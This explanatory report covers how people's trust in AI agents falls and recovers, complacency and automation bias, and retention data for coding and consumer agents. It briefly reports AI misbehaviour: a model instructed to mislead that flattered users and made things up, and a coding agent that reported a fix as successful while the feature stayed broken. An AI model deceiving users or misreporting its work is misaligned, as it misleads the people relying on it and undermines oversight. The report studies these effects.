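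How an AI words its response to a failure can make little difference to how much trust it regains. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, about 500 participants rated how far a simulated AI doctor had restored their trust after a failure. Ratings averaged 3.99 when the chatbot took the blame and 3.77 when it blamed something else, and 4.03 when it had a humanlike manner and 3.72 when it didn't. Blame accounted for 0.8% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.008) and manner for 1.6% (η² = 0.016). The experiment compared styles of repair with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them improved on saying nothing.

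Failures seem to have much larger effects. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 people three rounds of simulated investment advice. One inaccurate recommendation accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust (η² = 0.141). Unlike most researchers, they found that an explanation greatly helped restore trust, and may have raised it above its original level for some participants. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

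That is a good result if the explanation tells a user where the system is weak, because she can then trust it less on those tasks and go back to trusting it on the rest. If the explanation only sounds competent, her trust rises while the system stays as unreliable as before. In the Beta model, a message changes neither count, so it should affect trust only if it tells the user something about future performance. "I misread the date because the invoice uses the American format" does that, but "I'm sorry for the confusion" doesn't.

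In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 participants compared apologies from chatbots that had made a mistake. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, though this varied with the situation. The study did not measure whether they would trust the chatbot's next answer.

Studies disagree about which message works best, partly because they don't all test the same thing. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six elements an apology can include, among them regret, an explanation, an offer to repair the damage and a promise that the failure won't happen again. The kind of failure probably matters too. Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, cite evidence that apologies work better when someone has failed through lack of ability, and denials when their honesty is in doubt. This may be partly because a person who believes the denial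 no longer thinks there was any dishonesty.

Findings on blame also conflict. The AI doctors did better when they accepted it, but *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which a robot's most effective explanation was that something external had caused the failure. If an agent falsely blames a slow website or an unclear instruction and the user finds out, she will doubt its other reports too. Denials can do harm even before then. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's denial caused people more discomfort than an apology or compensation did.

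Promises are risky for a system that will fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks has a 40% chance of failing at least once in the next ten. If it also keeps no memory of the failure, it has no basis for its promise.

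In an experiment with 240 participants, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored how trustworthy participants found a robot after it had made three mistakes. The University of Michigan School of Information describes the experiment in *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore*. An agent that has a 90% success rate and does one task per working day would fail for the third time after about six weeks on average.

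### Restored trust and restored use

Most experiments on trust repair end with a questionnaire, but people's answers can differ from their behaviour. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people's behaviour in a game showed more trust in a robot when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had its default voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite. Similarly, an apology could raise an agent's trust ratings without getting people to use it again, or vice versa.

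Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had seen the early failure regained some of their trust over the two hours but kept checking more than the other group. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group, and the gap did not appear to narrow.

The extra caution seems to have helped. Across all four groups, 9 of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses had come before that wrong diagnosis made no significant difference. Repairing trust completely after the first failure might therefore have left the students worse off.

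After a failure, people's use of an agent may fall much less than their trust in it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher had about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, after allowing for self-confidence. If that relationship is causal, a failure that lowers a user's estimate of accuracy by ten points would reduce their chance of delegating the next task from 60% to about 55%. Ten more points of self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds. Users who regain their trust in an agent may therefore still use it less than before if they have become better at the task themselves.

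In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people moved boxes in a computer game with a robot partner. When the robot failed, people trusted and liked it less, and became less dependable partners themselves. After an agent fails, its user might likewise take less care over her instructions, which would make another failure more likely.

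How much a failure should change a user's behavior depends on what she is deciding. In the worked example, a user whose estimate of the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 60% after a bad day should keep delegating with checks, because doing so breaks even at 25%. But a single failure in the first 50 tasks puts the agent's record below 98.1%, the rate at which it becomes worthwhile to stop checking. If she had already stopped, then even after a good apology she should resume checking.

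## Why do people keep relying on systems that are often wrong?

In most experiments on how trust falls and recovers, people learn straight away whether the system was right. People who use AI at work often don't, so they may keep relying on a system that is usually wrong. Being busy can have the same effect, as it did for the drone pilots who depended on alarms that made them worse at detecting failures.

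### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on this question. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

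Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who took the adviser's side at the end of the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right so far | Adviser half right so far | Adviser wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
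| 3 | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Participant sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment is the hardest test, because the fifth question was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among people who got feedback, it persuaded 67% if it had been right on the previous four questions and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong. That last difference could be due to chance, so the adviser's record had no detectable effect on people who got no feedback.

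Feedback also had a drawback. People who had seen the adviser proved right four times were more likely to follow it into a mistake than people who had seen no answers (67% against 38%). An agent's good record can likewise make its next error harder to catch.

People relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer. When the adviser was another participant, only 50% switched. After the AI had given four right answers, the share who switched to its answer was 90%, which is not a significant increase. After two right and two wrong, it was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the Beta model of trust, these users start with a high success count, and if they never learn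 how a task turned out, neither their success count nor their failure count changes.

Participants who got no feedback resisted many of the adviser's false claims, but they didn't treat the adviser itself as unreliable. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. On the last question of the second experiment, students followed the adviser that was always wrong as often as the one that was always right, although in a survey afterwards they rated the wrong one as making more errors (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Even with feedback, 61% of students in the first experiment took the worst adviser's answer when they were unsure of their own, and the group then rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

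People keep relying on these systems partly because a language model can argue. In the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 42% of participants when it held a conversation and 17% when it only stated an answer. Across the experiments, it succeeded more often when it flattered people, though it may have flattered them partly because they were already starting to agree. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade.

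Several features of the experiments probably made people easier to sway than they would be at work. The questions were so hard that participants initially got about half right, which is no better than guessing, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. It is reasonable for someone in that position to defer to a well-informed adviser, and participants had little reason to suspect that this one had been instructed to mislead them. They also earned nothing extra for being right. However, Jones and colleagues point out that AI systems might be more persuasive when they choose their own position or make unintentional mistakes.

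The finding about missing feedback also comes only from students at one American university, because everyone in the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, got feedback. Participants had all five conversations in one session and couldn't replace the adviser. The experiments therefore show that people can keep accepting bad advice, but not that they would choose to keep using a bad adviser for months.

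### How people stop watching

Human factors researchers use the term "complacency" for when people monitor automation too little because they assume it is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

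After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, seems to describe part of the same research and gives more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation dealt with 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56%) at low reliability, leaving the rest to the participant. From the fifth block on, the group with varying reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while the group with constant reliability continued to catch few. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant-reliability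 group then improved but never caught up with the varying-reliability group.

In the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the automation detected 87.5% or 56% of malfunctions. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the result suggests that people can become complacent about a consistently poor system if its behaviour gives them no reason to check it again.

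The simulation also didn't show participants their own mistakes. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on. If the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds. Participants got a visible response only when they caught a fault, so automation that missed seven of 16 faults could look better than it was. Users of an AI agent are in much the same position when it reports success on a task it failed.

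*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, finds that people become complacent when other work competes for their attention. Watching the system less can be sensible, but not when it misses nearly half of all faults and those faults are important. People who don't see the faults can't tell whether watching less is sensible.

### Following a recommendation against the evidence

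Complacency is a failure to watch the system, while automation bias is a tendency to follow a recommendation because a machine made it, instead of weighing all the available information. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews earlier studies with a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted its diagnosis, depending on the study. Most of them hadn't looked at everything they needed to verify it. People who had never seen the aid fail checked less, as in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment.

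In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three ways this happens. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent drafts a reminder to a customer who has already paid. She might approve it without opening the bank record. She might see the payment in the record but assume the agent knows something she doesn't. Or she might open the record, look at the payment and fail to take it in.

Because of the last of these, a log of what a user opened can overstate how much she checked. Requiring the bookkeeper to open the bank record before approving a reminder would prevent only the first mistake.

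### Does more automation make failures worse?

People may also handle a failure badly because the automation has been doing too much of the work. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid indicated whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right and worse decisions when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

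In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 studies that found the same pattern more widely. The degree of automation (DOA) rises as a system takes over more functions or performs them more independently. At higher degrees, people performed better and had less to do as long as the automation worked, but when it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of what was going on.

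Wickens gives an example in which people moved a simulated robotic arm around obstacles. Some steered it by hand, some followed a line on the screen that showed the right path, and some let an autopilot follow the line. They had several hours' practice and six trials with correct guidance. The seventh trial used the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The autopilot gave the best results when the guidance was correct and the worst when it was wrong. The line alone helped less but did little harm when it was wrong.

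Most participants in the 18 studies were students doing simplified tasks, and Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute that the result applies to experts. They first questioned whether such models predict much about complex work in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They then tested the trade-off with professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). More automation didn't significantly worsen the operators' handling of failures, and by one measure it made them more aware of the situation.

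Wickens and colleagues reply that the study didn't test a failure of the automation. A valve in the simulated plant failed, while the automation, which guided operators through their procedures, kept working. It isn't surprising that a working aid helps people deal with a broken valve. They add that the study had few crews and didn't measure routine performance, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. The first objection seems enough to show that the study doesn't refute the trade-off. But the trade-off remains largely untested among experts at work, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge.

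Agents are at the high end of this scale because they both choose actions and carry them out. If the trade-off applies to them, the bookkeeper will find it harder to sort out a failure by an agent that handles the invoices from start to finish than a failure by one that only flags late payers. But the more capable agent will also have saved her more time for other work in the weeks before it failed, which is a reason to keep it.

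### How far can reliability fall before anyone notices?

An agent can also get worse without an obvious breakdown, for example after a model update or a change in the kind of invoices it receives. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how large such a decline must be for people to report it in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. Sixty people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. During training, they got used to an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points for the next 100 screens. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a button as soon as they thought it had become less reliable.

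The table shows the drop at which, by the researchers' estimate, a participant had an even chance of having pressed the button.

| Screens inspected since training | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 screens are extrapolations, since the largest drop anyone experienced was ten points. The low figures at the bottom also make participants look somewhat better at detecting declines than they were, because people sometimes reported a decline when there was none. Under the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of falsely reporting a decline within 100 screens if the aid had started at 75%, and a 9% chance if it had started at 90%. So the people with the worse aid needed a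 smaller drop partly because they were more likely to report a decline whether or not there was one.

After 80 or more screens, people needed a larger drop in reliability before they reported that the better aid had got worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as bad luck. People are often right to do this. An aid that is still right 90% of the time will make four or more errors in 20 screens about 13% of the time. An aid whose reliability has fallen to 80% will make four on average, so 20 screens are too few to tell reliably whether the aid has got worse.

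These conditions made a decline easier to notice, because the participants knew one was possible, had to look for it and verified the aid's work as they went. A bookkeeper who gives her agent one task per working day would need 20 weeks to see 100 results, even if she checked them all. If she has stopped checking, she sees only the failures that later come to her attention. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people updated their judgements of a system's reliability more slowly than it changed, and didn't always adjust how often they accepted its advice.

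### What continued use says about reliability

People may keep using an unreliable agent if they don't notice many of its failures. So the more failures they notice, the better evidence their continued use is that the agent is reliable.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good, failing on 2% of tasks, or bad, failing on 20%, and that its user stops using it once she has noticed three failures. If she notices every failure, she has a 92% chance of still using a good agent after 50 tasks, but only about a 0.1% chance of still using a bad one. Her continued use then raises the chance that the agent is good from 50% to more than 99%. If she notices only one failure in ten, she will almost certainly still be using a good agent, but she also has a 92% chance of still using a bad one, so her continued use raises the chance that it is good to only 52%.

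Retention figures alone can't show how reliable an agent is, even with more users. If 920 of 1,000 users were still using an agent after 50 tasks, they could be noticing every failure of a good agent or missing most failures of a bad one. Someone would have to check a sample of the agent's work to find out which.

Continued use alone shows at most that users haven't noticed enough failures to make them leave. It is weak evidence of reliability, because people who notice many failures can still have good reasons to stay. In the worked example, an agent is worth using at any success rate above 25% if its user checks everything. Other people stay because their employer requires them to or because the alternatives are worse.

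Continued use is good evidence that a system is reliable when users get clear feedback quickly and easily, suffer the consequences of failures themselves, and are free to leave. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a crash can run the program again and see within seconds whether the fix worked. If the agent usually failed, she would soon know and would have no reason to keep asking, so her continued use is good evidence that it can fix crashes. It is much weaker evidence that the agent's code will be easy to maintain, because she may not find that out for a year.

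Jones and colleagues point out that much of what people ask AI about lacks this kind of feedback. The results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late. A failed job application has many possible causes besides a bad cover letter. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot.

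Even ideal feedback may need time to work. In the first of the four experiments, participants saw the right answer immediately, at no cost, and most still sided with an adviser that had been wrong all four times. But they were learning. On the earlier questions, where they were surer of their own answers, 56% of those who disagreed with this adviser gave in during the first conversation, and 35% did in the fourth. Months of such feedback would probably have a larger effect than four conversations, but no group in these experiments got that much.

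People can also get good feedback on one kind of error and none on another. If the bookkeeper's agent sends a payment reminder to a customer who has already paid, the customer complains within a day or so, but a customer who owes money and gets no reminder has no reason to write in. If the bookkeeper is still using the agent after a year and has had few complaints, it probably sends few wrong reminders, but it could still be overlooking many unpaid invoices.

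## What do usage records show about who keeps using AI agents and who stops?

Usage records show how long people outside the laboratory keep using their agents and what they do when one fails. The records usually can't show whether people keep an agent because it rarely fails or because they don't notice its failures. Most of these records come from programming, where software logs much of the work.

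### How long do software projects keep an agent?

Some projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, run agents automatically. GitHub starts the agent according to a workflow file in the project's repository (its folder of code), for example when someone proposes a change. For *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched about 196,000 active repositories and found 6,345 that had contained such a workflow at some point. About 38% of the current workflows review proposed changes, 34% sort incoming reports and requests, and only 6% write code.

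Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of repositories drop all their agent workflows within a month of first adding one, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Another 174 repositories removed their workflows on the day they added them.

These estimates come from a Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which accounts for recent adopters having had little time to quit. Suppose 100 repositories add an agent and 10 drop it in the first month. Of the remaining 90, 40 added it too recently to have a second month on record, and 5 of the other 50 drop it in their second month. The estimated chance of lasting two months is therefore 90% × 90%, or 81%. Counting the repositories that still have the agent would give 85%, because it assumes that all 40 recent adopters will stay a second month. In the actual data, 72.5% of the repositories that had ever had an agent workflow still had one when the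 researchers copied them in October 2026, but by the curve's estimate only 56% keep one for a year.

The rate at which repositories drop their agents also falls over time, from 10% in the first month to about 6% a month over the next two and about 4% a month for the rest of the year. Projects may come to trust their agents more, but the average rate could also fall without any single project becoming more likely to keep its agent, if agents suited some projects badly and those projects tended to drop them first.

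Some removals had no obvious connection to how well the agent worked. Thirty-three repositories belonging to the software company Pulumi removed their setup files for GitHub's Copilot agent together, and 32 repositories for the programming language R dropped their workflows on a single day. Each group probably reflects one central decision but appears in the curve as more than 30 departures. A project that moves its workflow to a shared file in another repository also seems to have stopped using its agent, although the agent may still be running.

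Other features of the data make retention look better than it is. Ogenrwot and colleagues examined workflow files, which don't show whether anyone uses what the agent writes, so a project whose members ignore all of it still counts as a user. A project that replaces a disappointing agent with a rival also still counts, because the curve measures how long projects keep any agent at all.

### Who kept using Microsoft's coding agent?

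*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used records from a single employer, Microsoft, to track which engineers kept using AI agents. The study followed tens of thousands of engineers from January to April 2026, while the company was offering them Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Programmers run both agents by typing commands.

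The retention results cover only Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as retained if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use. This measures whether engineers formed an early habit, but doesn't show whether they kept using the tool after those two weeks.

| Compared with engineers for whom this was not true at all | Change in odds of trying Copilot CLI | Change in odds of staying with it |
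|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager had recently used it | +82% | +22% |
| Had used Copilot in a code editor on at least 60 days in the previous three months | +83% | −12% to −15% |
| Had created two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |

Changes in odds look larger than the corresponding changes in percentages. If half of the comparison group stayed, odds 31% higher would mean that 57% stayed, and odds 15% lower would mean that 46% stayed.

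Whether people's colleagues used the agent was the best predictor of whether they tried it themselves. Their colleagues may have passed on useful tips, or people in similar jobs may have found the agent useful independently. Murphy-Hill et al. couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Career stage and years at the company made little difference to who kept using the agent.

Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. If so, some of those who stopped using the agent still relied on AI as much as before. The busiest programmers were the most likely to keep using the agent, perhaps because they had more work it could do. None of these factors measures how often the agent succeeded, so the results can't show whether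 people who saw more failures stopped using it sooner.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted either agent in the first week merged 24% more pull requests over the four months than they would have otherwise. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the agents' use. But four months is a short time, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells one of the agents.

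Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and told them to switch to Copilot CLI. Any drop in Claude Code use in the following months could therefore reflect this decision rather than the engineers' loss of faith in the tool.

### What do users do when an agent fails?

People usually respond to a coding agent's failures by correcting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work on 50.2% of prompts. Interruptions accounted for 4.5 percentage points of this, and the rest were corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user sent back a screenshot of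 the feature still broken.

A language model labelled the prompts, and its "corrections" include cases where users supplied information they had left out, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent failed half the time. The model also rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or higher on a success scale from 0 to 100. A correction may take only a sentence, so an agent that needs many corrections can still save time.

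Users committed (saved to the project) 59.4% of the lines of code the agents wrote and deleted about 30%. In the first version of the dataset, from April 2026, the committed share was 44.3%. Agents may have improved, but the dataset also grew from 205 to 707 repositories and its mix of agents changed, so the two figures describe different users.

Users may also keep more of an agent's output because they check it less. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, which they call vibe coding, with sessions where agent and user both contributed. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines when vibe coding and 56% when they shared the work. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in the shared work. Vibe coding still grew from under 20% of sessions in February to more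 than half in recent months.

How long code lasts after a project accepts it isn't a clear measure of quality either, since code can last because it is good or because nobody has looked at it again. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines written by people and agents. They ran 22 analyses of whether people changed code from Devin, a highly autonomous agent, sooner than human code. The answer was yes in 15 analyses when they treated each line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

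The worst failures are probably missing from SWE-chat, because its logging tool publishes a session only when the user commits some work. If the user abandons all of the agent's output, the session may leave no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were abandoned this way and scored zero.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, including some that users gave up on. The researchers had Claude rate how expert each user seemed at the task. They counted a session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices abandoned 19%, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. About 60% of novices' troubled sessions still succeeded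 at least in part, compared with about 80% for users of intermediate skill or above.

An agent's success rate depends partly on who is directing it, so the same agent can be worth using for one person and not for another. The size of the gap in success rates between novices and more skilled users is uncertain, because Claude judged both skill and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes badly can make its user look less skilled. These figures also don't measure how many novices stopped using Claude Code, since someone who abandons one session may start another later.

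### Do experienced users check less?

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does after one prompt.)

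Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely overall. A new user who has to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. Many interruptions also aren't about mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, 17% were because it was slow or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

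Some of the difference may come from which users keep using the agent. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the start, and the other 80 never do. If all 20 of the automatic approvers and 30 of the others are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody changed their habits. If individuals did change, they may have had good reason to trust the agent more, or they may have become complacent, as people did in the laboratory when automation seemed to be working.

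Anthropic also has one of the few records that measure both an agent's success rate and how often people intervene. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a better agent makes fewer mistakes for people to correct, so interventions could fall even if people watched it as closely as before. Anthropic's employees may also be unusually willing to use an agent their own company makes.

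People don't seem to rely on an agent more as soon as its model improves. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users' habits and ambitions were changing too.

### Why do so few people use agents to order a taxi?

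Outside programming, some agents have hardly any users. In the week of Halloween 2026, AI agents from other companies booked four Uber rides and about 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports these figures from Uber's earnings call, and similar statements from DoorDash and Airbnb. The chief executive of DoorDash, a food delivery company, said that agents had brought in "maybe several hundred orders in total". Airbnb's chief executive said that agents made "a very non-material number" of its nearly half a million daily bookings.

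These numbers don't show that the agents failed. As the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 points out in *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), Uber didn't say how many bookings people attempted through an agent or how many failed partway.

Lack of need is a good explanation for the Uber figures. Uber's chief executive said customers take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride. Suppose telling an agent where to go takes 15 seconds and checking the price and pick-up point takes another 15. By the earlier formula, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 60%, but even an agent that never failed would save only 20 seconds. If briefing and checking took more than 50 seconds, using the agent would take longer than ordering by hand, even if it always succeeded.

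Airbnb's chief executive instead said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, so an agent would take over something they enjoy. He and his counterparts aren't neutral, since all three companies are developing their own AI tools and have reason to want customers to stay in their apps.

Distrust probably plays some part. A marketing director at Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, told Osmonbekov that shoppers aren't confident in letting agents choose for them and want to know how an agent would use their card details. Their concern is as much about privacy as reliability, so a better success rate wouldn't resolve it.

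Some of the new agents were also available to few people. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its Dots assistant in September only for Pro subscribers, partly because it needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, about a month after Uber and DoorDash reported their figures.

Consumer agents may find more use in jobs that people don't currently do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an assistant that notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought and, with her approval, requests a refund of the difference. Few people would watch for that themselves, so the agent isn't competing with a 50-second alternative. But this is a company's description of its own product and doesn't show that people use it this way.

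OpenAI's earlier consumer agent, ChatGPT Agent, lost most of its users. Launched in July 2025 to do tasks on a subscriber's computer, it peaked at four million weekly users, about 11% of paying subscribers, according to The Information. It missed an internal goal of 10% of all ChatGPT's weekly users. Within months, it had fewer than one million paying users, The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. The article attributes the decline to problems with speed, reliability and security, but also to people not knowing what the agent was for or that it existed.

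Those last two reasons better explain why people never started than why they stopped. Usage peaked around launch, when many users were probably just curious. Weekly counts also can't distinguish people who gave up from people who have a suitable task only once a month. Unreliability may have driven many users away, but the drop in usage doesn't show how many.

Over a similar length of time, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew from five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to roughly eight million by mid-July, according to company figures in The Next Web (2026). Programmers have long tasks to hand over and can often test the result within minutes, so an agent can fail often and still be useful to them. But these totals don't show how many people stopped using Codex. The total would have been the same if two million users had left and five million new ones had joined.

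### Do people leave the agents they complain about?

People's opinions of AI are often more negative than their use of it suggests. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most common concern. Few developers in Stack Overflow's survey trusted AI with important decisions, but most of those who used coding assistants or agents did so every day.

An agent can be well worth using and still need checking, so its user might complain about it every day and have no reason to stop. This may be true of many people in the SWE-chat data, who object to half of what the agent does but keep using it.

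Surveys also suggest that wary users don't always check carefully. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who found monitoring agents more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. When asked what would lead them to give agents more autonomy, 66% mentioned reliability, but 59% mentioned being able to limit the agent, see what it was doing or undo its actions, so a higher success rate might not be enough for many of them.

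### Could usage records isolate the effect of reliability?

Hardly any of these sources connect an agent's measured success rate to whether the same people kept using it, so it is hard to say how much of any rise or fall in use is due to reliability.

Cost also affects who keeps using an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a press report that the heaviest AI user at Meta used 281 billion tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, in 30 days. At the list price of one Anthropic model, that would have cost more than $1.4 million. A company may cut off such a user even if it has no complaint about the quality of the work. An employer that requires its staff to use an agent can keep usage high even if the agent wastes their time.

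An agent can become more reliable and still lose users if a rival improves faster. For example, if its success rate rises from 80% to 90% in a year while the rival's rises from 80% to 97%, it may lose most of its users that year.

A developer could directly measure how reliability affects continued use by randomly assigning users to two versions of an agent, one more reliable than the other, and comparing how many in each group still used it months later. Price, novelty and the available competing agents would be the same for both groups. The developer would also need to check a sample of each group's tasks for failures that users missed.

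## What does an average success rate hide from someone deciding whether to rely on an agent?

Someone choosing an agent usually can't see its usage records or run a randomised trial. She is more likely to find a benchmark score, which is the agent's average success rate on a fixed set of test tasks. If her tasks are similar, she can use the score to estimate roughly whether using the agent and checking its work would save time. The score doesn't show which tasks the agent fails, whether it fails the same ones every time, how much harm its failures do or how easily she would notice them.

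### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

Suppose the bookkeeper has ten regular tasks and a choice of two agents. The steady agent always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing each of the ten. A benchmark that ran every task once would give both a score of about 80%.

Running each task several times separates them. Researchers use three measures: pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

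pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark reports the average of each measure over its tasks.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@3 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| pass^3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| pass^10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

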